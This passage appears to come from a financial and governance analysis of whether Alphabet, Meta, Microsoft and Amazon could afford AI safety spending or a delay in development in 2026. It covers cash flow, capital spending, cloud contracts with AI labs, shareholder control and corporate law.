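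Meta has added to its cash by borrowing. In the last three months of 2025, it sold $30 billion of bonds and generated only about $14 billion of free cash flow, while its cash and securities grew from $44.5 billion to $81.6 billion. At the end of June 2026, it had $90.3 billion of cash and securities and $83.7 billion of long-term debt (Meta, 2026). It plans to list a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for investment.

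Amazon sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2025. It needed $42.4 billion over the year, so it must have drawn on its savings or borrowed again to cover the rest.

Microsoft leases some of its equipment but had not yet borrowed on the debt markets, according to AlphaSense's summary. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that its finance chief, Amy Hood, expects free cash flow to stay positive through the financial year ending in June 2027. It may be only slightly positive, because Microsoft expects capital expenditure of more than $50 billion in the December quarter. Capital expenditure across the four companies should exceed $700 billion in 2026.

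### What restraint would cost

Outsiders can only estimate what more spending on safety would cost. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide work full time on technical AI safety. If Alphabet alone hired another 600 at $2 million a year each, including their computing, it would spend $1.2 billion a year, which is less than three days of its operating income. At $5 million each, the total would still be under 2% of its annual operating income. Alphabet can pay the $1.2 billion even with negative free cash flow, since an extra $300 million a quarter would have widened its shortfall by about 3%.

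Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked for far more in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), arguing that companies should give safety at least a third of their AI research and development budgets. The companies don't report those budgets. As a very rough ceiling, a third of Alphabet's capital expenditure would have been $17 billion in the quarter, or 42% of its operating income. The real figure would be a good deal lower, because many of the new chips serve customers rather than research. But a commitment close to that scale would force Alphabet to build less for other purposes or raise more money.

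The main expense of safety work may be computing rather than salaries. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." While that lasts, Microsoft gives up rental income whenever it uses chips for safety work, even if it bought them long ago. The shortage also makes it cheaper to pause training. If Google stopped work on a new model, it could rent out the idle chips straight away, although the customer might be a rival training its own model.

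Microsoft could afford to turn away a very large customer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the prospectus it published in October ahead of its planned share listing. If Microsoft had turned this contract down because it thought Anthropic was moving too fast, it would have given up about $6.9 billion a year, less than 2% of its current annualized revenue. Demand is so strong that Microsoft could probably have sold most of the capacity to other customers.

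Fairly modest cuts in capital expenditure would have closed the cash shortfall. Alphabet would have broken even on free cash flow by spending $42.3 billion, about 18% less than it did but still 77% more than a year earlier. Meta would have needed a cut of 6%, and Amazon, whose figure covers twelve months, a cut of 20%. All three could therefore have paid for very fast expansion out of their own cash, and they need outside money because they chose to expand even faster.

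These calculations assume that the cuts wouldn't have reduced cash from operations in the same period. A new data centre takes time to earn anything, so this is reasonable for Alphabet's one quarter but less so for Amazon's full year. It is harder to estimate how much managers could have cut at short notice. Some of Alphabet's commitments run past 2031, and a company that cancels an order may still owe part of the price. The easiest spending to cut is whatever isn't yet under contract. If Alphabet held its 2027 spending at the 2026 level, it would save $100 billion, more than it raised in June, but it has probably already committed to some of that spending.

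An 18% cut in building also wouldn't necessarily slow the development of stronger models, because Alphabet could take all of it from the capacity it rents out and leave Google DeepMind's share alone. Anyone who wanted the cut for safety would have to insist on which capacity was cut, as well as how much.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would make a lab wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A wait that the law required of every lab wouldn't count as restraint in the sense used here. If a company waited alone, the cost would depend on whether it also kept the new model off the market.

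Suppose first that the company sells the model as usual and only keeps it out of its own research. Its researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime, so they lose less than the full length of the wait. If the new model would multiply the speed of research by k, a wait of d days leaves the company behind by:

d × (1 − 1/k)

If a model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 90-day wait puts the company 30 days behind where it would have been, or 60 days if the model makes research three times as fast. So the wait sets the company back further as models become more useful for research, and Amodei's reason for wanting it also becomes stronger.

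Suppose Google also holds back the release, and no rival does the same. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the September quarter, or about $334 million a day. Assume that a fifth of this revenue depends on offering the newest model, and that half of that fifth goes elsewhere during the wait. Google would then lose about $33 million a day in revenue, or $2 billion over 60 days and $3 billion over 90. If all of that revenue would have been profit, the loss would be 5% to 7% of one quarter's operating income. Both fractions are guesses, but Google would remain very profitable even if it lost three times as much.

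Customers who never came back would cost Google more than the sales lost during the wait. Google Search brought in $63.4 billion in the quarter. If a rival's assistant permanently took 1% of that because of the wait, Google would lose about $2.5 billion of revenue a year, which over ten years would be about ten times the sales lost during the wait. Google's recovery from its late start against ChatGPT suggests that it could win most people back. But it had years to do so, and a rival that used the 90 days to build an even better model might be harder to catch.

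An independent lab would find the same wait harder to afford. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft alone would cost Anthropic, on average, about $1.1 billion over 60 days or $1.7 billion over 90, however little computing it used. Google could lose a similar amount and cover it from its search profits. Microsoft would still receive Anthropic's payments, so a large cloud company loses little when one of its customers decides to wait.

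### Has the slack gone, or is it in data centres?

Meta's settlement with the states is a rough test of how short of money these companies are. It added an unplanned $9.9 billion to Meta's costs, about eight times the yearly bill for 600 safety researchers. In the same results, Meta raised the bottom of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $130 billion to $135 billion. Meta may not have to pay the whole settlement at once, but a company with no spare money would still have had to cut something, and Meta did not cut its spending on data centres. It does economise when its managers want to, as it did in May when it cut staff at a cost of $1.2 billion in severance.

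This supports the view that the companies chose to spend their spare cash on data centres. Their operations still produce cash. Alphabet's brought in $127.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13% more than a year earlier, despite the weak third quarter. If managers decided to build less, the surplus would return.

The spare cash wouldn't return at once, because some of the decisions are hard to reverse. The companies have purchase commitments, and each year's building also adds to the costs of later years. Alphabet's depreciation, the part of its past spending that it counts as a cost in each period, was $8.4 billion in the quarter, up 49% from a year earlier. If half of the $200 billion it plans to spend in 2026 goes on servers that last six years, those servers will reduce operating income by about $17 billion a year, whether or not anybody rents them. Alphabet must also pay interest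 on its new debt. Jensen wanted debt to curb expansion, but the interest also limits what managers can spend on safety.

Data centres are also a risky way to store wealth. Google and Microsoft could rent out spare chips at a good price in 2026 because demand exceeded supply. They would most need that income if demand for AI fell, but then every other owner of chips would be trying to rent theirs out too. Chips also lose value much faster than buildings. About 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure now goes on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from half the year before, according to 东方财富网's *AI商业化兑现？* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. That would make it easier to slow down, because a company can reduce its capacity within a few years by not replacing old chips, though it would get back little of what it paid for them.

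The companies therefore still have profits to spare, but much of their cash for the next year or two is already allocated. This hardly affects safety research, which costs too little for the building programme to crowd it out. It matters more for a company that wants to slow down, because one that decided to do so in December 2026 might still be receiving chips well into 2027.

Roe's condition was that a company must still be able to raise capital after it has paid for its good cause. A company with negative free cash flow can meet that condition, since it may be spending heavily on good investments, and Alphabet raised $41 billion in a single quarter. But the steel monopolist in Roe's example could pay for its new furnaces out of its own sales, while Alphabet's plans for 2027 depend on new shareholders and lenders. Alphabet raised the money in June by offering investors a share in an AI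 expansion. New investors are unlikely to refuse because of $1.2 billion of safety research, but they might well refuse if Alphabet announced a long delay that its rivals weren't joining.

If Alphabet built about a fifth less, it wouldn't need outside money, so it could wait 90 days without first persuading anyone to finance the next data centre. Its share price would still matter, because its staff received $8.6 billion of their pay in shares during the quarter.

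## Is AI eroding the old businesses or feeding them?

The case for racing in self-defence depends on how much of a company's older business would survive if a rival built better AI. The 2026 accounts can't settle this, because all four companies were still competing hard at the time, but the accounts do show which older businesses have started to weaken.

### Google Search

Google's search revenue is still growing, but more slowly. It rose 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected, according to Gerut. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% after the third-quarter results. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that investors feared "AI cannibalizing the franchise", though they were also worried about the company's spending.

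Part of the slowdown comes from the comparison with 2025. Search revenue grew 10% in the first quarter of 2025 and 15% in the third, which made the comparison harder for the third quarter of 2026. Over two years, revenue grew about 31% in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and 28% in the third, a much smaller slowdown than the year-over-year rates show.

Google says that searches are growing at their fastest rate in five years. If searches are growing quickly while revenue growth slows, the extra searches are probably earning less than the older ones. The advertising figures in Alphabet's quarterly filing, as reported by Rijo, fit this. Paid clicks, which include clicks on advertisements in Gmail, Maps and Google Play as well as in Search, rose 8% in the third quarter and 11% over the first nine months, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half. The average price of a click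 rose 4% in both periods, so the slowdown came from slower growth in clicks.

Google's own AI summaries may be one cause, since people who have read the answer have less reason to click on anything. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of question that produce summaries. Google earns nothing from clicks on ordinary results, so a drop in those clicks hurts other websites before it hurts Google.

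People use chatbots to find information they once looked up elsewhere. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and other economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025. But only about 2% of messages concerned products to buy, the kind of question advertisers pay most to appear beside.

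Someone who starts using a chatbot may keep using Google. Semrush, which sells software to search marketers, studied Americans who first tried ChatGPT in early 2025 and found that their use of Google did not fall afterwards. People who try new technology may be spending more time online in general, so they might have searched even more without ChatGPT. Still, use of Google has grown so far, although the research firm Gartner predicted in February 2024 that use of traditional search engines would fall by 25% by 2026.

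The biggest scare came in May 2025, during hearings on remedies for Google's search monopoly. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true, because iPhone owners can also search in Google's own app. Cue also had a reason to stress the threat, since Apple was receiving about $20 billion a year from Google and the judge was less likely to ban those payments if he thought AI was already weakening Google. Google's search revenue grew faster in each of the next two quarters than it had before Cue testified.

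### Why search revenue could hold up and then fall

Google's steady revenue is weaker evidence than it seems that its search business is safe from AI, because most searches earn little or nothing. Suppose 80 of every 100 searches are about subjects like history and homework and carry no ads, while the other 20 are about things to buy and earn $1 each. If chatbots take 40 of the searches without ads, Google loses 40% of its searches but no revenue. If an AI assistant then takes five of the shopping searches, Google loses only five more searches but a quarter of its revenue.

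Rising prices can also hide a loss of business. Google sells advertising space by auction, so when there are fewer spaces, advertisers may bid more for each. Something like this has already happened on the other websites where Google places advertisements. According to Rijo, the number of advertisements shown there fell 14% in the third quarter and the price rose 14%, so revenue fell only about 2%. In Search, clicks and prices are both still rising. Advertisers will pay more only while the customers they gain are worth the price, and they can leave more easily once another company offers a good place to advertise. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

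American newspapers went through a decline of this kind. Their advertising revenue kept growing for about ten years after the web became popular, peaked at nearly $50 billion in the mid-2000s, and then fell by about half by 2012. In 2005, anyone looking only at their accounts would have thought the threat from the web was exaggerated. One important difference is that Google also makes one of the leading chatbots and can put advertisements in it.

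Shopping searches are therefore the ones to watch, and there are early signs that assistants are reaching them. In 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can carry out tasks for its user. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first six weeks. Mark Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day. He said they used it most often for shopping, with an average purchase of more than $200. Muse is small beside Google, but a few million people shopping through an assistant matter more to Google's advertisers than a much larger number asking one history questions.

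### Meta's advertising

AI has so far helped Meta's older business more clearly than Google's. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Meta showed 10% more advertisements and charged 14% more for each. Meta partly credits AI systems that choose which content and advertisements people see, but hasn't said how much of the growth they caused.

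Meta reports that advertisers who followed the recommendations of its AI assistant for businesses got nearly 5% more sales or other results at the same cost per result, and increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses that didn't follow them. Businesses that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others, so the tool probably accounts for less than the full 9%.

Meta needs good AI to rank posts and advertisements, but it doesn't need the best chatbot. Its ranking systems learn from what billions of people watch and click on, and no independent lab has that data. If Meta stopped trying to build the most capable general model, it could keep improving those systems and rent a chatbot from another company. Evidence from 2026 suggests that not having the best model wouldn't do much immediate damage to Facebook or Instagram.

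Zuckerberg's fear makes more sense if the rival is a company that comes between Meta and its users. Meta has some experience of this with Apple, which in 2021 began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. A company that supplied everyone's personal assistant could have much more influence than Apple had, because the assistant might read people's messages, choose their videos and do their shopping. A more familiar danger is that a rival with better AI might take people's attention with better recommendations, as TikTok did.

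Muse is Meta's attempt to own that assistant. If it succeeds, Meta could earn commission on purchases as well as advertising revenue. Meta has not published revenue figures for Muse. Of the four companies, Meta also has the least to fall back on, because about 98% of its revenue comes from advertising and it has no large cloud business.

### Office software and Azure

Microsoft charges for office software mainly by the number of people who use it, so it would lose subscriptions if AI agents replaced some of those people. If a company with 1,000 staff replaced 200 of them with agents, Microsoft would have to charge 25% more for each remaining subscription to earn the same amount. Investors took the risk seriously in February 2026, when shares in many software companies fell sharply after Anthropic released new tools for its office agent.

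The damage hasn't reached Microsoft's sales. In the September quarter, Microsoft reported that revenue from Microsoft 365's cloud products grew 18% for businesses, after adjusting for a one-off benefit a year earlier, and 17% for consumers. Revenue from Windows licences and devices fell 22%, but that is weak evidence about AI, because many people were replacing computers in 2025 before Microsoft stopped supporting Windows 10.

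Microsoft is also trying to charge for the agents. Herrera reports that Copilot, its AI assistant, started slowly but had 30 million paid users by the summer, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. The number of customers who pay by usage grew by more than 75% in the September quarter. Usage charges would let Microsoft earn money from an agent that had replaced a subscriber, although customers might buy their agents from another company.

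Azure is growing much faster than the office software. Its revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, and much of the demand comes from AI companies. OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop (2026) points out in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. Copilot, Microsoft's best-known AI product, brings in far less for now. Its 30 million users would pay at most $2.7 billion a quarter at the original list price of $30 per user per month.

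### Shopping and AWS

An AI assistant could change how people shop on Amazon without replacing Amazon. Someone still has to store products and deliver them the next day, and a chatbot company would find warehouses much harder to copy than a website. Amazon could remain the cheapest or fastest seller even if software placed the order.

Amazon's advertising is more exposed. Sellers pay Amazon to put their products near the top of its search results, and an AI assistant buying a kettle may ignore those positions. Advertising revenue was $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and advertising is probably much more profitable than selling goods. The two retail segments, which include advertising, earned only $10.3 billion of operating income a year later, so they might earn very little without it. Amazon has tried to control how AI assistants shop on its site, and in November 2025 it sued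 Perplexity over an AI browser that could buy products there for users.

AWS has gained from AI much as Azure has. *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years* (Bishop, 2026) puts AWS's third-quarter revenue at $46 billion. AWS already earns most of Amazon's operating profit, so Amazon would keep its largest source of profit even if it lost much of its advertising revenue.

### Cloud profits now come from AI

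Google Cloud grew faster than either of its larger rivals. Its revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and its operating margin reached 36.2%. Together the three cloud businesses took in about $110 billion in the September quarter, about $39 billion more than a year earlier. Google Cloud added more than twice as much revenue as search did over the year and supplied about four-fifths of the growth in Alphabet's operating income.

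This changes the argument about using old profits to pay for restraint. Roe's steel monopolist could cover its losses on aluminium because people would buy steel whatever happened to aluminium. The cloud companies were once in a similar position, because they rented storage and computing to banks, shops and television services. They still do, but the newest part of their profit comes from AI, including from the labs they compete with.

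The contracts with those labs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic disclosed its commitments before it listed its shares in November 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums however little computing it uses. OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) lists $250 billion that OpenAI has promised to spend on Azure and $248 billion that the two labs together have promised Amazon. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon from the $248 billion leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI. The table also gives the stakes in Anthropic at its listing, taken from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

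| | Stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's minimum spending | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4% | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | No published figure |
| Amazon | 14.6% | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | About $138 billion |
| Microsoft | No published figure | $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | $250 billion |

Google's figure is well below the $200 billion over five years that The Information reported earlier. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, could not establish whether the two figures cover the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more computing on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, though some of that money will go to other suppliers.

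Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's current annualized revenue. The equivalent share for AWS is about 6%. But the labs make up much more of the business AWS expects in future. At the end of September, AWS customers had signed contracts for about $578 billion of future work, and the two labs' commitments would be 43% of that if Amazon counts all of them.

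Some of this money came from the cloud companies. Google has invested about $33 billion in Anthropic, which is roughly what Anthropic must pay Google over two years. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, which is also one of its largest customers. So part of the revenue a cloud company records from a lab can be money it invested in that lab. This matters less for Anthropic than it did, because its customers paid it $17.0 billion in the September quarter, which more than covered its $9.9 billion computing cost.

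### If the labs slowed down

A slowdown in AI could therefore reduce the profits that were supposed to pay for it, by an amount that depends on who slows down. Google's cloud customers would keep paying if Google delayed one of its own models, but Google Cloud could lose revenue if those customers slowed their own AI work.

In a slowdown, Anthropic's minimum payments would limit the damage to Google and Amazon at first. At the end of September, it had enough cash, short-term investments and unused credit to cover more than two years of payments at the rate due over the next twelve months, even before it sold new shares. But its own customers can mostly cut their spending whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and Anthropic warned investors that it needs rapid growth to meet its commitments. If the slowdown were long, Anthropic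 might be unable to pay Google and Amazon what their contracts require.

If Anthropic stopped paying Google $16.5 billion a year and Google couldn't find another customer for the chips, Google's cloud profit could fall by as much as $4.1 billion a quarter, more than a third of what Google Cloud earned in the third quarter. Google would save some electricity, but it would already have paid for the buildings and equipment. The loss would be far smaller while other customers are queuing for chips, but that queue might disappear if every lab slowed at once.

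Slowing the development of new models would probably reduce cloud demand more than slowing their use. Anthropic spent about $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, by Zinner's figures, but Kahn puts the direct cost of serving its customers at $2.4 billion. Most of the rest presumably went to developing models. A safety rule that let labs keep selling their existing models but made them train new ones more slowly could therefore still remove a lot of cloud demand.

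The investment agreements also reward speed. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more, but can postpone some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in stages that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up. Anthropic has usually beaten the revenue targets, so they may not affect its decisions much now. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the targets are redacted in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would make Anthropic miss one.

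A cloud company that built more slowly would lose business sooner. Anthropic can cancel parts of its agreement with Microsoft if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity. Microsoft had already told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

### Getting paid whoever wins

Selling to every lab has one advantage for restraint, which is that the seller doesn't need to win the race itself. Nadella told investors in July 2026 that AI models were "an input" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*). He wants customers to buy the software and computing around the models from Microsoft, whichever model they choose. Amazon's Bedrock works on the same principle. According to Lichtenberg, sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September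 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on each sale.

Stakes in other AI developers add to this protection. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, together roughly $260 billion more than the two had paid. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, though later share sales have probably reduced that. Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, which makes the Grok models.

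However, Google's stake in Anthropic is worth slightly less than one year of operating income from Google Services, the segment that contains search. If Anthropic's assistants replaced search, the stake would presumably gain value and offset some of Google's loss, but it would have to rise to several times its current value to offset all of it.

Microsoft has the opposite problem, because it depends heavily on OpenAI doing well. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed around 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft can tolerate OpenAI's models beating its own, but it would find it much harder to accept OpenAI slowing down or running out of money.

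### How ready is each company to wait?

Under the delay condition, a company has more reason to wait if most of its value would survive defeat by a rival, provided that an accident would do more damage than the defeat. Amazon comes closest to this position. Its shop would probably survive with less advertising, and AWS would go on selling whichever models customers wanted. Suppose Amazon would keep 95% of its value after losing. It would then gain from a delay that raised its chance of losing by 20 percentage points if the delay also cut the chance of a ruinous accident by more than one point. So Amazon could hold back its own Nova models at little cost. It has much less reason to stop supplying computing to OpenAI and Anthropic, and delaying Nova would hardly slow the race if their models were still on sale.

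Microsoft could also delay its own models fairly cheaply. Agents threaten its office software, but that business was still growing by 17% or 18% in September 2026, and Microsoft can sell other companies' models to the same customers. It is more vulnerable in Azure, which would lose revenue if OpenAI slowed down, however careful Microsoft itself was.

Google has more to lose. Search still brings in half of Alphabet's revenue. AI has not yet shrunk that revenue, but growth in clicks has slowed, as it would early in a decline. If a rival beat it, Google would still have a large business in Google Cloud and its stake in Anthropic, so its position is better than in 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and Google Cloud was still losing money. Google could probably accept a few months' delay to a model it mainly rents to businesses. It would be much less willing to delay a shopping assistant, because a rival's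 could do the most damage to search.

Meta may be the least willing of the four companies to delay its AI work, even though its accounts show the least damage from AI. It has no cloud business that would profit from a rival's success and no known stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, and AIStockWire lists it as the fourth-largest buyer of computing under contract. If people began to spend their evenings with another company's assistant, Meta would lose advertising revenue and have little to replace it. Its 2026 results don't suggest that this has started, so Meta could afford a delay now if Zuckerberg believed those results would last.

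## Who in these companies could choose restraint?

If Mark Zuckerberg decided that Meta should delay AI development, no shareholder could outvote him. The chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would need more support because others can dismiss them. Profits from the companies' other businesses can fund restraint only if someone with authority wants to use them that way and can withstand the reaction from owners and investors.

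### What the law lets directors do

American law gives directors considerable freedom to be careful. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were well informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were helping the company. A shareholder can't win a lawsuit just by proving that a decision lost money. They would have to show, for example, that the directors hardly looked into the question or stood to gain personally.

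The rule can protect eccentric decisions. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major-league baseball team without lights for night games at home, and a shareholder sued because he thought this was costing the club money. According to the lawsuit, the club's president, Philip Wrigley, believed that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court rejected the claim in 1968 (*Shlensky v. Wrigley*). The judges largely supplied the business reason themselves, reasoning that a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt the club too.

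A board that held back an AI model could give a better reason than Wrigley's. It could say that an accident would bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, which is the franchise value argument in terms a judge would recognise. That reason should justify almost any amount of safety research the companies are likely to do, and a delay of several months.

The protection weakens when directors admit that they aren't trying to benefit shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founder and the chief executive of Craigslist, who together owned most of the company, wanted to keep it as a community service that charged for very few advertisements. eBay owned about 28%. The two men adopted a "poison pill" partly to protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths. The plan would dilute eBay's stake if it bought more shares. Judge William Chandler struck it down, writing that he couldn't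 accept a policy that admittedly "seeks not to maximize the economic value" of a for-profit company.

But Chandler didn't order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements. He was reviewing a defence against another shareholder, and Delaware courts examine such defences more closely than ordinary business decisions. So the case limits what directors can say about their motives, and how far they can entrench themselves, more than it limits how cautious they can be. A board would take a legal risk if it announced that it was making its shareholders permanently poorer for the sake of humanity, but it would be fairly safe if it said it was avoiding a disaster that could ruin the company.

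Shareholders also can't easily use the law to demand restraint. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, who argued that because most of Meta's investors also own shares in many other companies, its directors should consider the harm Meta did to the wider economy. The judge held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in Meta, not as owners of other companies. The business judgment rule also protects a board whether it spends $200 billion on data centres or decides to wait.

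The independent labs have somewhat more legal room to choose restraint. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Directors of such companies must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Craigslist's owners could have made a better argument if their company had taken this form, but it didn't exist in Delaware until 2013.

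### Who has the votes

Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer run Alphabet, but they have the final say because together they hold most of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings, reports that Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3% on 6 April 2026. They own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and make up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but 58.9% of its votes. Other investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, or Class C shares, which carry none.

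Page and Brin control Alphabet only while they agree. If they disagreed about AI, the Class A holders, with 41.1% of the votes, could decide which of them won. Zuckerberg controls Meta alone, with about 61% of the votes on roughly 13% of the shares, according to its 2025 proxy statement. Meta plans to list non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without diluting his control.

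Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. Index fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock are among the largest holders of both, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, owned a little under a tenth of Amazon in 2025. The chief executives, Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Andy Jassy at Amazon, can act freely while investors are content, but a small shareholder can put pressure on them if it persuades the big funds that something is wrong. In 2013 Microsoft promised a board seat to the investment firm ValueAct, which owned less than 1% of its shares. Microsoft had announced a week earlier that its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, would retire.

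A controlling shareholder who wanted restraint could therefore protect it better than Nadella or Jassy. But the people with control seem to want speed. Zuckerberg has said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than move too slowly. Page rarely speaks in public. Elon Musk says Page once called him a "speciesist" for worrying that AI might replace people, though the two men fell out over AI and only Musk has told the story at length.

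Brin's recent views are clearer. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports that he holds no executive title but has used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Dario Amodei's proposed wait is meant to slow that kind of work. Brin doesn't seem to need a formal process to direct resources. The board's Executive Committee, made up of Page, Brin and Sundar Pichai, didn't meet in 2025.

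### What control protected at Meta

Reality Labs, Meta's headset and smart-glasses business, is the best measure of what a controlling shareholder can do with other people's money. Its operating loss grew every year from 2020 to 2025:

| Year | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 19.2 |

The total is about $84 billion. Meta expected its 2026 loss to be similar to 2025's, which would take the total past $100 billion by the end of the year. The $84 billion alone would have paid for 600 extra safety researchers for about 70 years.

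Investors did object. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit spending on the metaverse, his planned virtual world, to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta forecast bigger losses at Reality Labs, and the next day its shares fell by about a quarter. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs in November, but Reality Labs lost $2.4 billion more in 2023 than in 2022.

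At a company without a controlling shareholder, the board might well have closed Reality Labs or replaced the chief executive. Zuckerberg could wait, and he didn't seriously cut back on virtual worlds until late 2025 and early 2026, when AI and smart glasses had become more attractive uses for the money. If he had cared as much about AI safety as about headsets, Meta's other shareholders couldn't have stopped him from spending $84 billion on it.

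But control doesn't remove every limit. Gerstner couldn't vote Zuckerberg out, but the fall in Meta's shares came shortly before the job cuts and probably influenced them. The share price matters to Zuckerberg because he owns a great many shares and Meta pays many of its staff partly in them. Reality Labs also offered the prospect of growth, since Zuckerberg hoped to own the next computing platform after the smartphone. He hasn't shown that he would accept losses on this scale for something that promised no growth.

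### Shareholders' votes on AI

Alphabet's shareholders voted down all ten shareholder proposals in June 2026, including four explicitly about AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the results without Class B shares by assuming that their owners cast every vote with the board.

| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
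| Report on misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Outside shareholders almost unanimously wanted equal votes. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* contains the text of that proposal, which would have given the board about seven years to phase out the founders' extra votes. But the AI proposals would have failed even without those extra votes, so Page and Brin didn't block a majority that wanted more caution. The AI proposals asked only for reports and a clearer assignment of duties, and none asked Alphabet to delay a model or build less.

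In 2024, a proposal for Meta to report on AI misinformation received about 17% of all votes, or roughly half of those Zuckerberg didn't control. At Microsoft, where no shareholder has extra votes per share, a proposal for a report on the sources of its training data received about 36% in December 2024. An AFL-CIO proposal for a board committee on AI at Amazon received about 10% that year. The Microsoft proposal and Alphabet's most popular AI proposal both concerned training data, which raises copyright and privacy issues that can cost shareholders money fairly soon.

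Alphabet's board opposed all ten proposals in 2026. In response to the one about its Audit Committee, it pointed to a Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), that committee helps oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It met once in 2025, though it couldn't be expected to do much in its first three months. Its remit would let its members ask hard questions about a dangerous model if they wanted to.

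### What investors punished in 2026

Shareholders can object by selling their shares as well as by voting. In 2026 they sold Alphabet twice after it reported strong results. Its shares fell by nearly 7% in July, according to *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* (Roytburg, 2026). Amazon's shares fell in October (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*), while Meta's rose by 5% after its results (Euronews, 2026, *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth*).

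| Results | Shares | Growth | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
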